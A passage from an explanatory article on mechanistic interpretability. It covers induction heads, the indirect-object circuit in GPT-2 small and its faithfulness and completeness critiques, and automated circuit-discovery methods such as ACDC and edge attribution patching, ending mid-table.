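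Unlike the curve circuit, QK and OV circuits don't require anyone to select nodes or decide which weights are too small to matter, because every head has exactly one of each. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match changes every individual matrix but leaves the products the same. In that respect, the circuits depend on the network rather than on the analyst's choices. But they need not do anything intelligible, since even a network with random weights has them.

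These matrices are also enormous, with around 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues wrote that no algorithmic mystery remained in a one-layer model, but that it contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head. They summarised an OV circuit by its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of those same tokens, which is roughly what copying means. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying.

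### The induction circuit

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads also read the output of first-layer heads, so the QK circuit of a second-layer head expands into a sum of terms. The query and the key can each receive information directly from the embedding or through any first-layer head. With twelve first-layer heads, this gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms, and an analyst again has to decide which of them matter.

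In the small model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the most important terms came from a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token. Its output influenced the keys of several second-layer heads, an arrangement they call K-composition. They named these second-layer heads induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

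One of their test passages was the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, in which the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose "Mr Dursley" has appeared once and the text has now reached "Mr D" for the second time. At each position, the previous-token head has already added a copy of the token before it:

| Token in the first "Mr Dursley" | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the current "D"? |
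|---|---|---|
| Mr | whatever came before "Mr" | No |
| D | "Mr" | No |
| urs | "D" | Yes |
| ley | "urs" | No |

The induction head forms its query from the current "D". Its keys come from the added copies, so the best match is at "urs", where the copy is also "D". The head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "urs". Once the model has produced "urs", the same steps lead to "ley". In terms of matrices, the relevant part of the attention score is

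```
t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E) t_(j−1)
```

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K belongs to the induction head and W_OV = W_O W_V to the previous-token head. The score for position j depends on the token at j − 1, which is why the head attends one place further on than the match. As Barez and colleagues point out, an induction head cannot do this without the earlier head. Someone who looked only at its attention pattern would see it attend to "urs" without seeing why.

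Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. The heads still attended to the right places. The explanation also predicts positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit (which should copy) and the K-composition term (which should match identical tokens), and all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The researchers considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but a strong connection could have had either sign. They did not treat the eigenvalues as proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it supposedly copies.

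They later corrected a diagram that, because of a bug in their software, had shown significant composition with only one first-layer head. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The faulty calculation had measured something close to what an induction head needs from a previous-token head, so it had filtered out most other interactions. The two-head circuit is therefore best understood as the simplest version of the mechanism, since some induction heads in the model where it was first described use additional heads.

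"Circuit" also has two meanings here. A QK circuit is a matrix product used to describe one head, while the induction circuit consists of at least two heads and the path between them. Most later work on language models adopted the second meaning, which is closer to the one in *Zoom In*, except that the nodes are heads.

### Induction heads in larger models

Elhage and colleagues reported that large models contain many induction heads, which rely on the same K-composition. Barez and colleagues agree that the core principle carries over, although the mechanism becomes more complicated in models with more layers and MLPs. Researchers usually identify these heads with a prefix-matching score, which measures how much of a head's attention goes to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) calculated the score for eight small open models. The highest-scoring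 head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

These scores are good evidence that induction heads are universal, at least among models of this kind. They are weaker evidence for a universal induction circuit, because they measure what a head attends to, not how the model computes that attention. Two models with equal prefix-matching scores could have different circuits. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head, which works when the residual stream contains information about position. A first-layer head can find the earlier "D" and copy its position to the current token, and the second-layer head can then attend to the position after the earlier "D". This method changes the query instead of the key. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* notes that it is impossible in models that keep positional information out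 of the values heads copy.

Induction heads seem to form in regular patterns. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when they appear during training, regardless of model size. Whether they form depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training data and how reliably the first token predicts the second. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that when a modified two-layer transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. Experiments in the same paper found that only three of these dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. This is some of the best support for the discovery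 view, since in this simple setting the mechanism has a definite form in the weights and its origin can be traced through training.

Researchers have also asked how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up new patterns from its prompt without any change to its weights. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used invented token sequences and set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could partly do the task. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

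Ordinary text is harder to predict than these sequences because a word like "the" or "New" can be followed by many different words, even within one document. A head that only copied what came after the last "New" would often be wrong. The same paper argues that in such cases induction heads adapt their attention to the context, which goes beyond the two-step mechanism described above.

MLPs also contribute to copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head from the smallest model lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Across the eight models, the MLP's effect was comparable to the head's or larger. The paper therefore claims only that induction circuits contribute causally to in-context learning, and does not rank attention above the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues had excluded MLPs from their models and called this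 a major weakness of their work.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two groups can overlap, so before removing heads of one type, the researchers excluded the top 2 per cent of the other. They tested a standard model, a model that had gained layers during training and a looped model, which runs the same layers several times. When they removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more of their ability to learn from examples than the standard model did. In all three models, removing function-vector heads reduced that ability more than removing induction heads did.

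For the looped model, the researchers counted each use of a head separately and removed the uses one at a time. The weights are the same in every use, so a circuit as *Zoom In* defines it, with weights as edges, would contain that head once. A circuit drawn on the computational graph can include one use of the head and leave out another.

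## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues started with a behavior of GPT-2 small and looked for the components that produce it, whereas research on curve detectors and induction heads had started with components and worked out what they do. They chose sentences in which one person gives something to another, like the Mary-and-John example. They defined a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior", so what counts as a circuit came to depend on a task. Its nodes also became whole components instead of the features used in *Zoom In*.

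### The task and the proposed algorithm

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates by filling in names, places and objects at random. Each template has two versions, with the first two names swapped. The example is ABBA (Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the answer). If it started with "When John and Mary", it would be BABA.

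Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of 49 per cent. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names, and the logit difference does not include those words.

A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
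2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads implement this algorithm. They sort the heads into seven classes by what each head does and where in the sentence it does it.

| Class | Heads | Active at | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
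| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and provide another signal that "John" is repeated |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Read these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
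| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Copy names if the name movers are missing |

The negative name movers make the answer worse. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes. The induction heads also play an unusual role here, since their output points to the first "John" instead of predicting the next word.

Some heads fit their labels loosely. Wang and colleagues call one of the duplicate token heads and two of the induction heads "fuzzy" because they also attend to other words. Such labels can be hard to reproduce. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent re-examine the heads of several published circuits. One head in another model's circuit for the same task was labelled "previous token", but when the researchers tested it on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the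 previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The search began at the logits and moved backwards. At each stage, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that directly affect the part of the circuit they had just identified. Ordinary patching is unsuitable for this because changing a head's output affects everything downstream, so a large effect may come through other heads. They therefore developed path patching, which isolates the direct route from one head to a chosen receiver:

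1. Run the network on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output taken from the three-name run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more, inserting only the recorded value at the receiver and letting everything after it respond normally.

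If the logit difference falls, the direct route was helping the model find the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The MLPs respond normally throughout, so a "direct" route may pass through them.

With the logits as the receiver, three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, produced a large fall. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.) These heads are called the name movers, and on average 59 per cent of their attention goes to the right name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed names through the heads' value and output matrices, the core of the OV circuit described earlier. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect on the logits and were called the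 negative name movers.

Next, the researchers made the name movers' queries the receiver, because the query determines where a head attends. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject.

These heads could be marking either the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the name, the position or both pointed to the wrong person. The results roughly followed a simple formula:

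```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name
```

Each term is 1 if its signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name term is 0 if the name is random. The formula gives 3.30 when both signals are correct, where the measured value was 3.55, and −3.30 when both are reversed, where the measured value was −3.16. In the reversed case, the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". The position matters more than the name, so step 2 of the algorithm mostly avoids a place in the sentence, although the written version mentions only names.

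Two more stages led from the values of the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate token and induction heads, and from the keys of the induction heads to the previous token heads. The evidence for these stages is thinner, and Wang and colleagues list several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run.

The researchers also left every MLP in place. They expected attention heads to matter most because heads move information between words, and removing any single MLP after the first had little effect on performance. However, removing all the MLPs after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means that the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The 26 heads therefore need the MLPs to perform the task, although the researchers did not count the MLPs as part of the circuit.

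### How a list of heads becomes a function

To test a set of heads on its own, researchers must decide what the other heads should output. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces each of the other heads' outputs with its average over a chosen set of sentences. They chose sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Every ordinary task sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved that fact, and the ablated heads could then have supplied part of the answer.

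They also took a separate average for each template. Each position has the same grammatical role throughout a template, so the average preserves that role. An average across templates would blur it, because the fifth word may be a name in one template and a verb in another.

With these choices made, the circuit C defines a function C(x), the logits that the network produces for a sentence x when every head outside C has its average output. Its performance is

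```
F(C) = average over task sentences of
       (logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name)
```

The averages also preserve the information that a name should come next, so the 26 heads are a circuit only for choosing which of two names it is. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers interested only in this choice should use mean ablation, while those who want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next should use zero ablation.

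### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good circuit. Here M is the full model, and C \ K means C with the set of nodes K removed:

```
Faithfulness:  |F(M) − F(C)| is small

Completeness:  for every subset K of C,
               |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small

Minimality:    for every node v in C, there is a set K in C \ {v}
               such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large
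```

Faithfulness means that the circuit performs about as well as the model. Completeness requires the two to stay similar when the same parts are missing from both. Minimality requires each node to make a difference in at least one situation, possibly one in which other nodes are missing.

Their example of why faithfulness is not enough is a model M with two identical pathways, C₁ and C₂, joined by OR, so that the model succeeds if either pathway works. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, since F(C₁) = F(M) = 1, but it is not complete. If K = C₁ is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 1.

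The two pathways, C₁ and C₂, are complete together. They are also minimal, even though removing a single node v from C₁ changes nothing as long as C₂ works. The definition of minimality allows removing a set of nodes K before testing v, and K can be all of C₂. Removing v then lowers the score from 1 to 0, so v counts as necessary.

Many later papers use "minimal" to mean the smallest subgraph that is still faithful. By that standard, C₁ is a circuit, C₂ is another, and the two together are too large. Both definitions describe the same network correctly, but they disagree on whether it contains one circuit or two. (Researchers have since found alternative circuits for the indirect-object task itself.)

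The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, recovering 87 per cent of it. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers, and the fuzzy heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so it would be the better circuit if faithfulness were the only criterion.

Completeness was the main argument for the larger circuit. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. With these removed, the larger circuit still behaved much like the model, while the smaller one did far worse than the model. But a third method, which built K one head at a time to maximize the gap between circuit and model, found gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit and similarly large gaps for the smaller one. One of these sets contained two name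 movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers couldn't explain what such mixed sets had in common. Completeness is meant to hold for every subset, so the larger circuit doesn't meet the paper's own criterion.

Every head passed the minimality test, some of them barely. For backup head 9.0, the researchers first removed all the name movers, negative name movers and other backup heads. Removing 9.0 as well lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1 per cent of the model's original score.

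Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into three statistical tests. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random sentence. The second checks whether the rest of the network, with the circuit removed, still contains information about the task. The third checks for edges that matter no more than randomly added ones. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, while two circuits written into the weights by hand passed them. The tests are demanding, and Shi and colleagues add that the published circuits they tested are far from random subnetworks.

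### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed any others. They expected performance to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching with those three heads removed, they found that other heads had taken over the copying.

They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit, choosing only heads that affected the logit difference by more than 2 per cent and did not already belong to another class. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary. Before the damage, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names, one attended mostly to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts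 of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the redundancy again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head under any score based only on each component's behaviour in the undamaged model. A search that tests one component at a time can therefore miss these heads.

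To solve this, they measure each head's importance twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by the increase. For a randomly chosen pair of one known backup and one other head, this ranking puts the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score based on the undamaged model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups compensate for the name movers in particular. Adding the highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

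Whether the circuit should include the backup heads depends on what it is supposed to explain. An account of how GPT-2 picks "Mary" in normal operation could leave most of them out, as the 13-head circuit does, but a researcher who wants to predict what happens when parts of the network fail has to include them. The redundancy is in the weights regardless of the researcher's purpose, and removing the name movers would reveal it.

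### What the 87 per cent depends on

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit in 2024, changing one detail of the procedure at a time. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit with edges, since each class of heads sends its output to particular other heads. But they had measured faithfulness by ablating whole nodes, so a retained head could still influence every later head in the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified. They consider this the best representation of the original hypothesis. The median faithfulness score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the model did.

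Using interchange ablation instead of mean ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of leaving out the ones that the circuit specifies. Some combinations scored below zero. The circuit did better on BABA sentences than on ABBA sentences, and its score rose with the number of three-name sentences in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

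The circuit's score depends even on whether the percentage is taken before or after averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent of the model's average. But it recovers 75 per cent on the first sentence and 200 per cent on the second, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Reversing the order gave substantially higher scores.

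Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences. In their tests, the scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

This weakens the claim about the algorithm in one respect. If the heads carried out the three steps as GPT-2 does, the circuit should match the model sentence by sentence, and the 87 per cent figure is not enough to establish that it does. Other evidence is less affected, because the copying test of the name movers does not involve ablating the rest of the network, and the experiments on position and name change only the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. However, Miller and colleagues suggest that a different test might have led the original researchers to include other edges and so infer a different algorithm.

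Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely. No standard method has emerged since. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation as a check. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and acknowledges that it is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

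### Sentences in which both names are repeated

The three-step algorithm can be tested on sentences in which both names occur twice, because step 2 then removes both and step 3 has nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences, for example by adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle. GPT-2 then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John instead of Mary had no such effect, so the model relies on repetition. But it still got most of these sentences right, even though the algorithm gives no answer for them.

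Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the circuit and the model on sentences of this type. One set mentioned Mary twice, adding "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, and another mentioned her three times. The table shows the average logit differences, including those of extended circuits they built afterwards.

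| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model did worse on the new sentences, as expected. A circuit that implemented the algorithm should have failed on them, but the original circuit did only slightly worse than before, and with three mentions of Mary its score was more than twice the model's.

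Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to mean ablation. In the original sentences, only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the paths from the second "John" to the duplicate token and induction heads but no such paths for other words. The new sentences repeat "Mary" too, but mean ablation removed that information when the circuit was tested. The S-inhibition heads therefore received only the signal about "John", and the circuit gave the right answer. The researchers call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject, and stress that the full model works differently. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", whereas in the circuit it attends mainly to "John".

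They then searched for new circuits with the same path-patching method. All 26 heads reappeared in the same roles. The circuit for two mentions of Mary needed only 10 edges beyond the original 110, and the one for three mentions needed 20. These edges carry the information that "Mary" is repeated. Adding them lowers the circuits' scores below the model's, to between 76 and 80 per cent of it.

Nainani and colleagues present this as evidence that the circuit generalises well, since the model reuses all of its parts. The model does reuse all the heads, but if edges are also part of a circuit's identity, the three types of sentence have three overlapping circuits, and the original one gives a misleading picture of what GPT-2 does with the other two types.

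The algorithm needs a larger correction. On the original sentences, "remove the repeated name" and "remove the subject of the last clause" always give the same answer, so those sentences cannot show which rule the model follows. When Mary is also mentioned twice, the first rule gives no answer and the second is always right. GPT-2 was right about 89 per cent of the time in Nainani and colleagues' version, which matches neither rule. Its heads seem to suppress both names to different degrees, and the model predicts the one suppressed less. Two of the S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually predicts "Mary". The model does better when Mary is named first, and head 2.2, one of the previous token heads, favours whichever name comes first.

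### Word order, objects and mistakes

The order of the names also matters in the original sentences. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence that GPT-2 small completed correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits formed two clusters, one for ABBA sentences and one for BABA. Name mover 9.9 appeared in both but received very different signals. In BABA sentences, where the right name is the second one mentioned, the main signal marked it as the second item in a pair. That signal doesn't help in ABBA sentences, where the head relied on more general signals about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits clustered by the wording of the template instead.

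If these descriptions of the signals are right, the three steps summarise at least two procedures that share many heads. Franco and colleagues treat the descriptions as suggestive, because one language model wrote them from examples and another judged them.

A circuit that works the way the model does should also make the same mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by running the 26 heads on sentences where GPT-2 chose the wrong name, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. With mean ablation, the circuit reproduced 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 15 per cent of its errors. With interchange ablation, it reproduced 41 per cent of the errors but only 91 per cent of the correct answers.

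They then searched for attention heads that would restore the errors and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On new sentences, the share of reproduced errors rose from 14 to 75 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41 per cent of the errors.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given, which is not part of the three-step algorithm. For 137 of them, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what they would have taken from the word "snack", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This restored the right name in 107 cases. Part of the effect came through the S-inhibition heads, so heads in the original circuit also respond to a word that should be irrelevant to the task.

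Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a more extreme case. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of 255 with other objects. They counted an answer as correct only if the next word the model produced was the right name, so the model could fail without producing the wrong name, and the rates are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of the word. But switching that feature off did not improve accuracy on these sentences, which went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.

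## Circuits found by automated search

Wang and colleagues planned each experiment on the indirect-object task after seeing the results of the last one, and they decided for themselves when to stop. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to search for the edges. An algorithm needs a stopping rule, so the researcher must specify beforehand how closely the circuit has to match the model. "Circuit" has since come to mean the result of an optimisation that looks for the smallest subgraph whose score stays close enough to the full model's.

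*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) makes this explicit. It ranks edges by importance, keeps the top k, gives every other edge its value from a contrasting prompt, and calculates

```
F(k) = (score with k edges kept − score with no edges kept)
       / (score of the full model − score with no edges kept)
```

The size of the circuit is the first k tested at which F(k) reaches a target of at least 85 per cent. The paper reports sizes for several targets.

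Conmy and colleagues represent GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,923 edges, which has 2^32,923 possible subgraphs, far too many to check individually. Every practical search method therefore takes shortcuts, and those shortcuts affect which circuit the method returns. A later section covers how hard the exact problem is.

### Pruning and subnetwork probing

Engineers have long pruned networks, removing weights to make them smaller and faster. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used pruning to find out what a network had learned. The usual way to test whether a language model represents grammar is to train a small extra network, called a probe, on its activations. But a powerful probe may learn the grammar itself. Cao and colleagues instead left the weights of the language model BERT unchanged and learned a mask that switches some of them off. Their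 method trains the mask, along with a simple output layer, to minimise

```
error on the task + λ × expected share of the mask left on
```

A larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork and usually a less accurate one.

A flexible enough mask might produce a solution that the model never used. To check for this, Cao and colleagues ran the same search on copies of BERT with random weights above the word embeddings. On dependency parsing, the task of working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other, subnetworks scored 87 out of 100 in the trained model and 54 in the random one. On labelling parts of speech they scored 93 and 88, so the trained model's high score is weak evidence about what BERT learned. Subnetworks of the random model can score well on this task because the embeddings identify each word, and many words almost always have the same part of speech.

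Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to mask heads and MLPs. They also tested it on a small language model that could no longer do the task because they had shuffled its weights. With learned masks, the shuffled model still imitated the original to some extent, especially when masked components were replaced with zeros. They took this as a sign that learning masks is somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

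### ACDC on a four-edge graph

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with the whole graph and tries removing one edge at a time, working back from the output. A removed edge carries the value it has on a corrupted prompt, such as a sentence with three unrelated names. After each removal, ACDC measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the subgraph's, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. ACDC leaves the edge out if removing it raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, and otherwise puts it back.

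Take a graph with four edges, in which A and B are early components whose own inputs do not matter here:

```
A ─────► C ─────► Out
         ▲         ▲
         │         │
B ───────┴─────────┘
```

With invented divergences, the search goes as follows for two thresholds:

| Edge tested | Divergence at τ = 0.10 | Decision | Divergence at τ = 0.05 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → Out | 0 to 0.90 | Keep | 0 to 0.90 | Keep |
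| B → Out | 0 to 0.04 | Remove | 0 to 0.04 | Remove |
| B → C | 0.04 to 0.11 | Remove | 0.04 to 0.11 | Keep |
| A → C | 0.11 to 0.95 | Keep | 0.04 to 0.60 | Keep |

For the same model and task, the circuit at the higher threshold is the path from A through C to the output. At the lower threshold, the circuit also includes B, because B feeds C.

The two-edge circuit ends with a divergence of 0.11, above the threshold of 0.10. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, not the total increase, so many small increases can add up.

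The order in which ACDC tests components can also affect which circuit it returns. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, so either head alone is enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the other was still enough, and then kept the second. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires both heads.

### What ACDC found in trained models

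One of Conmy and colleagues' tests used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. Other researchers had already traced a circuit for this greater-than task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the published circuit, and they included all five component types the earlier researchers had described. But Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the published circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of it.

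On the indirect-object task, ACDC returned nine heads at a threshold of 0.0575. All nine are among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and they are enough to do the task. At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included the negative name movers and several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the score instead, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. Removing a head that works against the right answer improves that score, so ACDC does not keep it.

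The effect of the threshold is clearest in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Given a function's list of parameters and a partly written description of them, the model has to name the next parameter. The table compares three ACDC circuits with one that other researchers found by hand. A positive logit difference means the right name scores higher than the wrong ones.

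| Subgraph | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on KL divergence, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one found by hand, which Conmy and colleagues count as a success. But both circuits favour a wrong answer on average. Of the three circuits, the 34-edge one most closely resembles earlier work but performs worst.

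### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It runs the model once on the original prompt and once on the corrupted one, and then makes a single backward pass. The backward pass calculates gradients, which show how fast the score changes as each activation changes. The effect of patching an edge is then roughly

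```
(corrupted activation − original activation) · gradient of the score
```

EAP keeps the k edges whose estimates are largest in absolute value, so the analyst chooses a number of edges instead of a threshold. EAP cannot use KL divergence as its score, because KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been removed, so every gradient is zero.

EAP's estimates of the effects of patching are poor. In the Python model, they explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. EAP nevertheless matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which Syed and colleagues call surprising. They also point out that agreement with circuits found by people is a noisy measure, because those circuits are imperfect. Running ACDC on the subgraph that EAP had selected worked better than EAP alone.

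A later version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), reduces one source of error. Suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of an activation until the activation reaches 2.5, and then stays flat. The activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching in the corrupted value lowers the score by 2.5. The gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP estimates the edge's effect as zero. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the two values. At 1, 2, 3 and 4 the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend EAP-IG as the default method in their software, CircuitKIT.

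### Edge Pruning, DiscoGP and the sheaf

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, from 2024, returns to learned masks but applies them to edges. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, using an objective that favours subgraphs that behave like the model and have few edges. As in ACDC, a removed edge carries either its value from a corrupted prompt or an average. The method scaled to Code Llama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. *MechRL* trains a single policy to remove edges, with a reward based on faithfulness. The policy then finds circuits for a behaviour that was not in its training.

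Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that an edge "removed" by these methods still carries most of its information, because its activation is replaced with the one from a corrupted prompt. On indirect-object sentences, the original and corrupted activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.597 when an unrelated sentence was used instead of the corrupted prompt. They argue that a circuit should have to work with everything else set to zero.

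DiscoGP learns masks for edges and individual weights. Its training objective favors subgraphs that reproduce the model's answers and whose removal leaves the rest of the network unable to produce them. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences, where random guessing between the two names would be correct half the time.

| Method | Edges kept | Weights kept | Accuracy of the subgraph alone | Accuracy of the rest alone |
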